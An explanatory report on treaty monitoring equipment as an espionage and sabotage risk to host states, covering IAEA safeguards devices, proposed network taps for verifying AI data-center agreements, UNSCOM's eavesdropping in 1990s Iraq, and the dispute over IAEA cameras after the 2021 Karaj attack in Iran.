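# Treaty monitoring equipment as an espionage or sabotage risk inside sensitive facilities

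## What is treaty monitoring equipment, and what does a host state fear from it?

Treaty monitoring equipment is hardware that a state or an international body places inside another state's facilities to check that it is keeping an agreement. The state that owns the facility, together with its companies, is the host. The party that relies on the readings is the verifier. Verifiers use equipment such as cameras because inspectors cannot stay on site all year. Hosts worry about the equipment because it stays in the facility after the inspectors leave and operates on the verifier's behalf.

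### What the devices record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, uses a lot of this equipment. In 2023, by its own count, it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission.

The cameras take still pictures at fixed intervals. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the interval ranges from one second to ten minutes or more, shorter in an enrichment plant and longer in a store where material has to be moved by crane. The cameras are installed in storage areas, in and near spent fuel cooling ponds, and at every point through which nuclear material can pass. Software detects movement in the pictures, and inspectors compare that movement with what the operator declared.

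Seals record much less. A metal cap seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and inspectors take the seal back to headquarters to check its markings against the originals. An electronic seal sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber and logs the time and duration of every opening.

Radiation detectors are installed at points that nuclear material has to pass. Some count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor core. On the pipes of an enrichment plant, a gamma-ray detector measures the uranium-235 in the gas, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total quantity of uranium. The device combines these measurements to calculate the enrichment level in real time. A power monitor on a research reactor instead measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much heat the reactor is producing. More heat than the operator declared could mean that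 the reactor has been making plutonium.

A network tap copies or records the data passing along a network link, so unlike a seal or a water gauge, it handles the contents of the facility's work. In the treaty literature, network taps appear mainly in proposals for AI data centers.

### AI data centers and the proposed taps

An AI data center is an industrial building filled with accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic that AI models need. A large one links many thousands of them with fast cables and needs power and cooling to match. The most valuable thing inside is often the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so a monitor sent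 to check one of these uses sits close to the others.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes two kinds of add-on device. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange with each other. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would help estimate a site's total computing, so that the verifier could check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes tapping every link between the data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash commitment for the traffic, a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits the host to a record's contents without revealing them. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the original records. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the matching record goes to a separate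 facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier.

These are proposals, and Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The same month Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that rules on data center computation could not be verified with the means then available, but could be after about five years of serious effort. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues were still estimating what it would take to build a demonstration device (roughly a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest spending on parts). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, but quotes an earlier judgment that the most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes continuous monitoring, is "not yet technically and organizationally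 feasible". In August 2026 Daley was treating a US–Chinese monitoring agreement as hypothetical. The risks of AI monitoring therefore have to be judged largely from designs and from what happened with older equipment in other kinds of facility.

### Leaks, break-ins and breakdowns

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects users of AI chips to resist verification because it might expose their data and software to "spies and saboteurs". Access that helps a spy may be useless to a saboteur, and vice versa, because they have different aims.

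One fear is that the equipment will leak secrets. The likely spy is the verifier's intelligence service, which could work through the inspectors or read their data, though an outsider could also intercept the data. The service may need no access beyond what the treaty grants. According to Daley, a monitor that works exactly as agreed could still reveal how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. A series of innocuous reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and the verifier can keep the reports and analyze them again with better tools. A rigged device could also record things that nobody agreed to. The spy could learn about a target, a weakness or a trade secret. Iraq accused UN monitors of this kind of spying in the 1990s, and Iran has accused the IAEA of it.

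A break-in requires more than a leak, because the attacker needs a way to send instructions through the device. This could be a connection to the host's network, a remote link that accepts commands, a maintenance visit, or a chance to alter the hardware before delivery. A metal seal on a drum offers none of these, but a tap wired into a data center's internal network might offer several. The attacker doesn't have to be the verifier, since a criminal group or a third state could find a flaw that neither party to the treaty knew about. A break-in can also gain the attacker more than a leak. Someone who reads a power meter learns something about a model, while someone who gets from a tap into the storage system may be able to take the model's weights.

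Monitoring equipment can disrupt a facility even without an attacker. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the host's concern as protecting secrets without interfering with the efficient operation of the facility, and an honest but badly made device can still interfere. The risk depends on whether the facility relies on the device to operate. A passive splitter diverts some of the light in a fiber and lets the rest continue, but the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose receives, cleans and re-sends the traffic itself, so the link stalls if the gateway does. A single typical link at the edge of a data center carries millions of packets a second. A deliberate saboteur, most likely a hostile state, would gain a way to delay or damage a rival at a time of its choosing.

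### The test-ban talks of 1963

Hosts had these worries long before data centers existed. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send teams to inspect suspicious sites. Daley writes that "inspections created both assurance and opportunities for espionage". By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven.

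In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson's cable, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, suggests that something else probably mattered more. In a letter to Khrushchev that December, published as Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur beside a sensitive defense installation, and called this "a real problem".

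On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the US envoy, Harriman, that the Soviet Union would no longer accept even one inspection. According to Harriman's report, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compared American assurances about espionage to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman replied that Khrushchev could keep someone in the room, and Khrushchev answered that the cat would have the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

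In the same conversation, however, Khrushchev still agreed to "black boxes", meaning unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. In the talks recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the Soviet delegates offered three stations and the Americans listed ten sites. The British ambassador said that ten would pose no security problem. The Soviet delegates replied that three were enough for the purpose, and did not mention spying. So a machine could be easier to accept than a person. But unlike a tap in a data center, a seismometer can stand far from anything secret. The verifier did not fully trust an unattended box in the host's territory either. Kennedy had wanted American or international observers to visit the stations now and then with their own portable seismometers and compare the readings.

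### Who gets to open the box

Because each side suspects the other, both check the equipment. In certification, the host checks that a device is safe and reveals nothing beyond what was agreed. In authentication, the verifier checks that the device and its data are genuine and unaltered. PNNL, a US government laboratory, notes that Americans speak of authenticating equipment, while the IAEA uses the word only for data. This report uses it for both.

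The two processes conflict over who handles the device last. MacArthur and colleagues observe that each party will typically want the final access, since whoever had the device last could have changed it. In the IAEA's cameras, for example, a sealed core that reveals tampering protects the optical sensor and the cryptographic keys that authenticate the pictures. The pictures lose their value as evidence if the host opens the core, but a host that is not allowed to open it has to trust that the housing contains only a camera. MacArthur and colleagues want both sides to refuse any "black box", meaning any part of the design that the other party does not fully understand.

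The host has some advantages, because the device sits in a building it guards and it can veto a design it dislikes. But in most IAEA inspections, as MacArthur and colleagues describe them, the inspectorate designs, builds and authenticates the equipment before the host gets an opportunity to certify it. They also say that the host requires total confidence, while the verifier requires only "appropriate" confidence. One reason is presumably that the host cannot undo the leak of a secret, whereas a verifier with doubts can ask for another measurement.

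Reciprocity is expected to restrain both sides because they take turns as host and verifier. That works between two nuclear powers, but it does much less for a state that hosts an international agency, because the agency has no comparable facilities to open in return.

Certification largely has to address the host state's fears. *Trusting Hardware and Software in Disarmament Verification Equipment* (2019), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists safety, security and information security, which correspond roughly to breakdowns, break-ins and leaks.

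### How sure does the host have to be?

A host state probably can't be fully confident in any device that contains a modern chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A host that insisted on certainty would have to refuse nearly every electronic device.

A verifier can check a sample of records if the host will cheat only when the chance of being caught is low enough. Cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described this kind of opponent, the covert adversary, in 2010, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the idea to AI agreements. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a host falsifies one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it, however many records there are.

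The model also applies when the verifier is the suspect. If a verifier would gain G from a hidden implant that goes unnoticed and lose L if the host found it, and the host finds it with probability p, then planting it is worthwhile only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. The host therefore deters the implant once p exceeds G/(G + L). If the verifier's loss would be nine times its gain, because exposure would wreck the treaty and end its own view into the host's facilities, then any chance of discovery above one in ten is enough. The host can therefore deter implants without finding every one, but it must be able to show that what it found was not an innocent fault.

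All of this depends on L staying large. A state that is ready to break off relations, or is preparing for war, may not mind being caught. If its loss from exposure, L, is only a tenth of its gain, the host needs better than a 90% chance of discovery to deter it, and that figure approaches 100% as L falls toward zero. Sabotage is harder to deter than spying because a saboteur may need the device only once, after the treaty has already collapsed, while a spy usually wants to keep listening and so has a reason to stay hidden.

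Checks before installation can deter even a state that would later no longer fear being caught. The state has to plant an implant before it can use it, often years before, when relations with the host still matter and it would still suffer if the implant were found. The checks protect less against an accidental flaw that the verifier notices and keeps secret, because the verifier has planted nothing that the host could hold against it.

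The calculation also assumes that whoever gains from misusing the equipment bears the damage if the misuse is discovered. That may not be true for an international inspectorate. If a member state's intelligence service uses the inspectorate's equipment for its own ends, the service gets the intelligence, but much of the damage on discovery falls on the inspectorate.

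## Has inspection equipment been used for spying? The UN commission in Iraq

The best-known case is from Iraq in the 1990s, and some parts of it are much better established than others. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program. In January 1999, US officials confirmed that UNSCOM's inspectors had brought listening equipment into Iraq to help find hidden weapons, and that the United States had kept some of the resulting intelligence for itself. That March, the Washington Post published a more serious allegation, that American technicians had hidden antennas in the radio relay for UNSCOM's surveillance cameras without telling UNSCOM.

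UNSCOM's chairman had approved the first operation. If the March report is right, no chairman knew about the second.

### The cameras and who built them

*Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes rules that Iraq signed in May 1991 only after the Security Council had implicitly threatened military action. Under these rules, inspectors could enter any site without notice and install remote-controlled monitoring equipment. Iraq had no right to refuse, which left little room for Iraq to certify the equipment.

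In April 1993 UNSCOM asked, through the US State Department, for hardware to monitor two rocket-motor test stands, each about 75 kilometers from Baghdad. The US Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory delivered two video systems within two weeks. They worked but were cumbersome and hard to expand. UNSCOM asked for a better design in May 1994, and the new hardware was working in June, which brought the number of monitored facilities to 25. International negotiations set these deadlines, and as a result the designers could not consider a wide range of international suppliers, according to the laboratory's paper *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996).

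The finished network had video cameras, other sensors and air samplers that collected traces of chemicals. Staff at UNSCOM's monitoring center in Baghdad could view the pictures in near-real time over radio links, according to *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling*, an abstract from Sandia National Laboratories. Published counts cover different parts of the network. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, wrote that closed-circuit video monitored dozens of factories. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* cites CIA figures of 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological weapons plants, and 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites. Sensors beside the cameras detected tampering, so Iraq could not secretly open a camera to check it.

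### The antennas in the relay

In the Washington Post of March 2, 1999, Barton Gellman reported on equipment installed in 1996 to carry pictures from distant sites to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer's summary in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed and operated the relay hid antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that these technicians were intelligence operatives and also maintained the system. At least two others whom the US government lent to UNSCOM to run the remote cameras were CIA employees. The operation reportedly lasted three years, and UNSCOM got nothing from it.

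The reported target was the Iraqi army's radio traffic, which had no connection with the monitored factories or with banned weapons. The relay was useful for spying because of its location. In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), a former employee of the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications, explains the advantage of listening from the ground. A satellite picks up signals from such a large area that the right one is hard to find, and a weak signal may not reach it at all. A camera relay also gives technicians an innocent reason to put up antennas and return to service them. A host could therefore hide everything of value from the camera and still lose secrets through the relay that transmits its pictures.

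The Post relied on unnamed government employees and on documents describing the classified operation. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and both men who had led UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia, denied knowing of it. Their denials are consistent with the Post's report that the Americans had kept the operation secret from UNSCOM. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told.

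Butler later went a little further in a July interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*. He called it a credible argument that someone had added "an extra circuit" to technical assistance in order to monitor extra traffic. He said he knew what he had approved but could not know what he had not been told. The allegation is credible because it is specific and Washington did not directly deny it, but it remains unproved.

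### The scanners that Ekeus approved

UNSCOM had its own reasons for listening to Iraqi communications. Iraq was moving weapons material around the country by truck and tracking the inspectors' movements. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan and revealed how elaborate the concealment was. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs.

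Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine intelligence officer, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the eavesdropping missions in 1996. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces the fullest account, a Washington Post article of January 8, 1999, based on US and UN officials. Inspectors mapped the frequencies of the Iraqi security services, recorded their traffic, and sent the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some of the messages warned weapons facilities that inspectors were coming and told them what to hide. These warnings were decoded too late to act on, but UNSCOM learned from the recordings how the concealment worked.

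Ekeus defends this in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000). He says the Security Council's resolutions allowed UNSCOM to use sensors, that Iraq was spying on the inspectors, and that he decided to eavesdrop in return. He insisted that the effort be multinational and not led by the United States. According to the Post, he also warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons could produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

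That risk was difficult to contain. Ritter told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that if his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But UNSCOM could discard only its own copy, and the governments that decoded the messages had already read them. Ekeus had approved the operation, so the inspectors were not acting outside their authority, but from Iraq's side it was still a hidden operation against the president's bodyguards, with foreign intelligence services processing the results.

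### The American takeover in 1998

Officials told TIME that by late 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared what would happen if Iraqis searched an inspector and found a scanner. The British were also tired of working through thousands of hours of conversation, 99% of it useless. The NSA offered a system that nobody had to carry.

The Post reported that in March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automated "black boxes". These monitored only the frequencies that interested the NSA and relayed the signals through a satellite link in a nearby country to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. TIME reported that Defense Intelligence Agency agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid the devices in ordinary-looking objects.

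UNSCOM also saw less as a result. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, while the NSA returned partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to read them. US officials said that they passed on everything relevant to the weapons search and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilize Saddam. UNSCOM could not confirm that it was getting everything relevant. Some of its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at Fort Meade.

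The participants disagree about why this happened and who agreed to it. Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, says Washington pushed Britain and Israel out to control the results and had not briefed UNSCOM once by the time he left. He also told Vest and Madsen that an Australian specialist sent to Baghdad that July had complained of collecting huge amounts of data without hearing whether any of it was useful. The specialist thought the operation went well beyond UNSCOM's job. US officials said the change was for the inspectors' safety and that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because of an investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel.

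Butler called it "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans. He told Scoblic that he had reduced UNSCOM's use of national intelligence services in 1998, and he accused Ritter of inventing meetings. Ritter may well be unreliable on some points, but his opponents' account supports him on the central one, since US officials said that Washington had taken over the collection and decided what UNSCOM would see. They contradict him on whether UNSCOM received anything back. Butler's denial is hard to reconcile with the officials' account unless he meant only that he had never knowingly served American purposes.

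Accounts differ on when the operation ended. TIME's sources said the devices left Iraq in the UN's baggage in December 1998, but the Post reported signs in January that the monitoring was continuing. Vest and Madsen noted that newspapers also disagreed about who installed the devices, with some naming one CIA spy and others several military agents. These details all come from unnamed officials, some of whom were defending themselves.

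### Did the eavesdropping guide the bombs?

US and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors left. A claim soon emerged that UNSCOM's eavesdropping had helped to choose the targets. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* attributes this claim to the Washington Post and Boston Globe reports of January 6, 1999. But Lynch wrote in the Globe report that it remained unclear whether the United States had used the intercepts to choose targets.

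Lynch did identify an overlap between the bombing targets and UNSCOM's investigations. The bombs hit the Special Security Organization, the headquarters of the Republican Guard and of Iraqi intelligence, and the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's personal security. UNSCOM had been investigating all of them. But this overlap would be expected whether or not the intercepts had guided the planners. Anyone who wanted to weaken Saddam's government would have put these organizations near the top of the target list, and the United States had satellites and aircraft to find them.

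The officials who spoke to TIME conceded that the devices had recorded information that could point to bombing targets, though one said that it "helped us only moderately". They had good reason to play down its usefulness, so the intercepts may have helped in choosing targets, but none of these accounts links a particular target to a particular intercept.

### How dependence created the opportunity

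UNSCOM relied on governments for almost everything. According to Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, it had no budget within the UN system and lived on contributions, especially from Washington, until Iraqi oil money began to pay for it about two years before the scandal. Its specialists were on loan, and it could not check their backgrounds. It could not easily have recruited elsewhere because, as Duelfer told Crossette, "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts."

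Several states took advantage of this. Commission officials believed that Russians had warned Iraq of inspections in advance, and Butler told Scoblic that non-American members of his staff were leaking reports to their governments. But an inspector on loan from a government could pass on only what he saw or heard. Hiding an antenna in the camera relay required control of the equipment and the people who serviced it, and the United States largely had that control over the cameras. UNSCOM had no independent technicians who might have noticed an extra part.

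In the listening operation, control of the analysis mattered more. While three countries decoded the recordings, UNSCOM could turn to the other two if one withheld something. It lost that protection when the United States took over both collection and decoding.

UNSCOM had already had this problem with aerial photographs. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and paid for every flight, and at first the film went to Washington, where American analysts chose what to point out. *Scott Ritter* (Sutterlin, 1998) records that UNSCOM got out of this arrangement by bringing in photo interpreters from other countries and asking for the rolls of film. In 1995, with American permission, it began taking the film to Israel, whose analysts were better at finding hidden mobile weapons. Ritter says in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that some US officials were "dead set against it" because they were losing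 control of the process.

Using more than one supplier protected the inspectorate but did little to protect Iraq, the host. Iraq had fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and it is unlikely to have felt safer knowing that Israeli as well as American analysts were studying its secrets. A host needs some way to limit what the equipment collects, and Iraq had none.

### Lost access and new rules

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. It banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and monitoring on October 31, months before the newspaper reports appeared, so the reports did not cause the bans. But they made it much harder for inspectors to return. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Iraq dismantled the cameras and air samplers. In August 2000 the CIA told Congress that the UN and the United States had difficulty assessing Iraq's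 weapons programs without access on the ground.

So even the state that had apparently gained most from the eavesdropping ended up knowing less about the weapons. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. They later concluded, in UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, that Iraq had worked on banned missiles while they were away, whereas monitoring had stopped such work in the early 1990s.

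UNMOVIC was the body that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. A UN panel that reviewed the disarmament effort that spring had not recommended weaker monitoring. It wanted the new system to be, if anything, more intrusive, but with UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. The organizational plan that the United Nations (2000) issued the following April addressed most of the weaknesses that UNSCOM had shown:

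- Most staff would be UN employees, forbidden to take instructions from any government. Experts whom governments supplied free of charge would need the chairman's express approval.
- Apart from the chairman himself, a single office would receive intelligence from governments. Intelligence would flow only toward UNMOVIC, although its staff could ask questions and say what they needed.
- UNMOVIC's own technical division would obtain equipment and take responsibility for installing and maintaining all of it.

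Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* links the one-way rule to the allegations of January 1999. But the rule on installation and maintenance bears more directly on the camera relay, because it takes that work away from a donor government's technicians. The rule does not cover everything that happens before delivery. Under the plan, UNMOVIC would still get equipment "in cooperation with" governments, and a component hidden in a device at the factory would still be there no matter who installed it. The plan also gave Iraq no right to examine the equipment.

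UNMOVIC's independence also had drawbacks. A Pentagon briefing paper, *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, argued that the new body's structure reduced American influence and warned that this might discourage Washington from sharing sensitive intelligence. The rules could not guarantee that staff would be loyal. When inspectors arrived in Baghdad in November 2002, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said that he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any to leave, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. He later found that UNMOVIC material had reached the Americans. He told MacAskill, in *Blix I was a target too*, that a staff member might have handed it over, though he thought this unlikely, or that someone might have broken into the secure fax.

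## Did nuclear monitoring help anyone attack Iran's facilities?

Nobody has published evidence that an IAEA camera, seal or sensor helped anyone attack Iran. Information that inspectors gathered over two decades may have helped, but there is not enough public evidence to know.

Iranian officials and newspapers tend to combine four accusations: that saboteurs used the agency's cameras, that inspectors were spies, that confidential information reached Israel, and that the agency's findings gave Israel and the United States a pretext for war. Some of these could be true even if the rest are false. The accusation about the cameras is the most relevant to monitoring equipment and the best documented.

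### The attack at Karaj

The TESA complex at Karaj, near Tehran, makes parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras in a workshop there under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the deal gave the agency more access than Iran's basic safeguards agreement did. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings, but under a temporary understanding the cameras kept running and Iran stored the recordings. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), this arrangement was due to end on June 24.

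*Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'* (Sinaiee, 2021) describes the June 23 attack as a drone strike widely attributed to Israel. Iran at first said it had foiled the sabotage, but Israel National News noted that satellite photographs later showed extensive damage. Iran took the cameras down and did not answer the agency's July 9 letter asking to check them. The agency asked again in August, and on August 30 Iran wrote that inspectors could examine them.

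Inspectors saw the cameras on September 4, more than ten weeks after the attack. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and sealed the media without examining it. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains.

An Iranian official said the sabotage had destroyed the storage device, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told reporters "We have doubts about that", according to Khera's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021). The loss made both sides' suspicions harder to test. The recording might have shown what the workshop was doing before the attack, and the recording unit might have shown whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

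Iran gave several reasons for keeping the cameras out. In early September its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the other parties had not kept their side of the 2015 deal, so there was no need for the cameras, iNFOnews reported. On September 12 he and Grossi agreed that inspectors could service the agency's equipment in Iran. Iran then refused to let them into the workshop, arguing that the agreement covered servicing equipment but not replacing damaged cameras. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) reports one failed attempt to enter the workshop that month and two in October.

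Iran put the accusation in writing on October 28, in a note from its mission in Vienna (Russian text in the IAEA's *Сообщение Постоянного представительства Исламской Республики Иран при Агентстве*, 2021). Iran said its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to carry out the attack. It asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that investigators could examine them. It also complained that the agency had not condemned three acts of sabotage against Iranian nuclear sites in two years, which had damaged some of the agency's equipment.

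The note announced an investigation but gave no evidence that the cameras had played any part. *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*, an Associated Press article from December (Gambrell, 2021), made the same point, according to its summary.

### Could the cameras transmit?

The agency's newer cameras encrypt their pictures and store them on a memory card, but they can also work over a network. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Surveillance Laboratory* (2015), inspectors collect the recordings by hand at some sites, and at others the equipment sends them to Vienna. The accusation therefore depends on how the agency had set up the cameras at Karaj.

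Iran and the agency described the arrangement in much the same way. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, said the cameras would store their photographs on memory cards that both sides would seal. "The IAEA will in no way have access to this data", he said in Tasnim's *Iran to Install IAEA Cameras at Karaj Complex after Detailed Reviews*. In August 2021, two months before Iran's written accusation, Grossi had asked to visit the sites covered by the temporary understanding and replace the storage media, explaining that equipment that does not regularly transmit to Vienna needs servicing every three months. The agency would have had less need to collect the cards if it had already been receiving the pictures.

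Grossi showed reporters a sample camera on December 17. He pointed out its batteries and storage and said a cyberattack was impossible because the camera was not connected to a network or computer, according to The Jerusalem Post. He also said the cameras could not transmit remotely once installed, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site*.

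If that is right, an attacker could not have received live pictures from the cameras or hacked them from abroad through a network. The attacker would have needed the memory cards, which were in Iran, or a transmitter hidden in a camera. Inspectors had not visited the workshop since February, so any transmitter they had planted would have had to work unattended for four months. It would also have added little to a drone strike on a building whose location was already known. Israel National News reported that Israel had put the plant on a list of targets it gave the United States in early 2020.

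These facts do not rule out a weaker version of the accusation. Until February 2021 the agency received the recordings in the normal way, and someone with access to them could have passed on the layout of the workshop. That would have been a leak from the agency's files, which examining the cameras could not have detected.

### The denial and the sample camera

In his report of November 17 (Spanish text, *Verificación y vigilancia en la República Islámica del Irán*, IAEA, 2021), Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea that the cameras had helped anyone attack Karaj. He said they were commercially available products that the agency checked on delivery and then kept under continuous control. He did not waive their immunity but offered to let Iranian authorities inspect them with IAEA inspectors present.

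These procedures make tampering less likely but don't rule it out. The heads of UNSCOM said they had known nothing about antennas in their camera relay, and an honest director general could also be mistaken about his own equipment. A tamper-revealing case would not reveal that someone had rigged a component before the agency received it. Grossi therefore claimed too much when he said that the cameras "cannot be violated by anybody" (quoted in Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). His narrower argument, that a camera with no connection could not have guided the attack, is much stronger.

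The two sides settled the dispute on December 15. Under the terms the IAEA published, it would give Iran a sample camera and technical information on December 19. Iran's security and judicial officials would analyze them with inspectors present, and the agency would install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. Kamalvandi said Iran was getting a sample because the other cameras had immunity, so Iran could not open them without the agency's consent. He said Iran's two other conditions, a judicial and security investigation of the sabotage and a condemnation of it by the agency, had also been met.

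This was a limited form of certification. Iran's experts could use the sample to check how that model stored pictures and whether it contained a radio, but not whether someone had altered one of the four cameras that were in the workshop on June 23.

Iran still let the agency install the new cameras. Masterson cites a report, based on unnamed senior sources, that the work was finished on schedule. If the experts had found a hidden transmitter, Iran would have had good reason to publish the finding and little reason to accept more cameras. But Iran was also under pressure to settle, because Washington had threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's board if the dispute was not resolved by the end of the year. Eslami said he wanted to deny Iran's enemies an excuse to obstruct the talks on lifting sanctions. Iran also gave up little, since it would keep the recordings until the United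 States lifted sanctions.

### What Iran gained from the delay

Iran restarted the workshop while it had no working IAEA cameras. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the workshop had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The newspaper's sources had no evidence that Iran was diverting centrifuges to a secret program, according to Davenport, but the longer the gap in monitoring lasted, the harder it would be for the IAEA to account for every part.

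A state that wants to work unobserved can use an investigation to keep inspectors out, and Iran's changing explanations strengthen the suspicion that it did so. Eslami's political reason for removing the cameras would have applied even if nobody had attacked Karaj. In Iran's defense, it said it had told the agency about the investigation in September, and a real investigation of sabotage can take months. Iran also moved the production line to what Kamalvandi later called a safer place, according to the Financial Tribune, which it is unlikely to have done if the danger was only an excuse.

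Iran may well have both feared another attack and welcomed a reason to exclude the inspectors. Its next large removal of equipment had more to do with the 2015 deal than with espionage. In June 2022 it told the agency that it would remove 27 cameras, an online monitoring system and a flow meter, and Grossi estimated that about 40 cameras would remain. Nuclear Engineering International notes that Iran was removing essentially everything the 2015 deal had added. If Iran had mainly feared spying, it would have had reason to worry about the remaining cameras too.

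### Inspectors under suspicion

Iran had accused inspectors of helping saboteurs long before Karaj. In September 2012, its nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, told the IAEA's annual conference that someone had used explosives to cut the power lines to Fordow, an enrichment plant 80 meters underground. A power cut can damage centrifuges. DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012) dates the explosion to August 17. Early the next morning, he said, an inspector asked for an unannounced visit.

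Abbasi-Davani asked whether the explosion and the inspection were connected, and who else could have got in so quickly to "record and report failures". He suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency, according to IOL. A saboteur would want to know whether the centrifuges had stopped, and someone inside the plant could find out more than a satellite could. But his only evidence was that the inspection came soon after the explosion. Unannounced inspections were part of the agency's job, and he did not show that this inspector had known about the explosion or had told anyone outside the agency what they had seen there.

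By 2021 Iranian guards were searching inspectors in ways that the IAEA called "excessively invasive". Diplomats had reported such searches at the Natanz enrichment plant, according to Tollast's *UN 'categorically rejects' Iranian claim it helped sabotage nuclear site*. A host has good reason to check what visitors carry into a sensitive building, since they could bring in a device that the treaty does not allow. But a host can also use searches to intimidate inspectors or make them reluctant to return.

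In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran had found "suspicious espionage chips" in inspectors' shoes. Later that month the hardline newspaper Kayhan cited hidden devices when it called for Iran to "blind the eyes of Mossad and the CIA", according to Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025).

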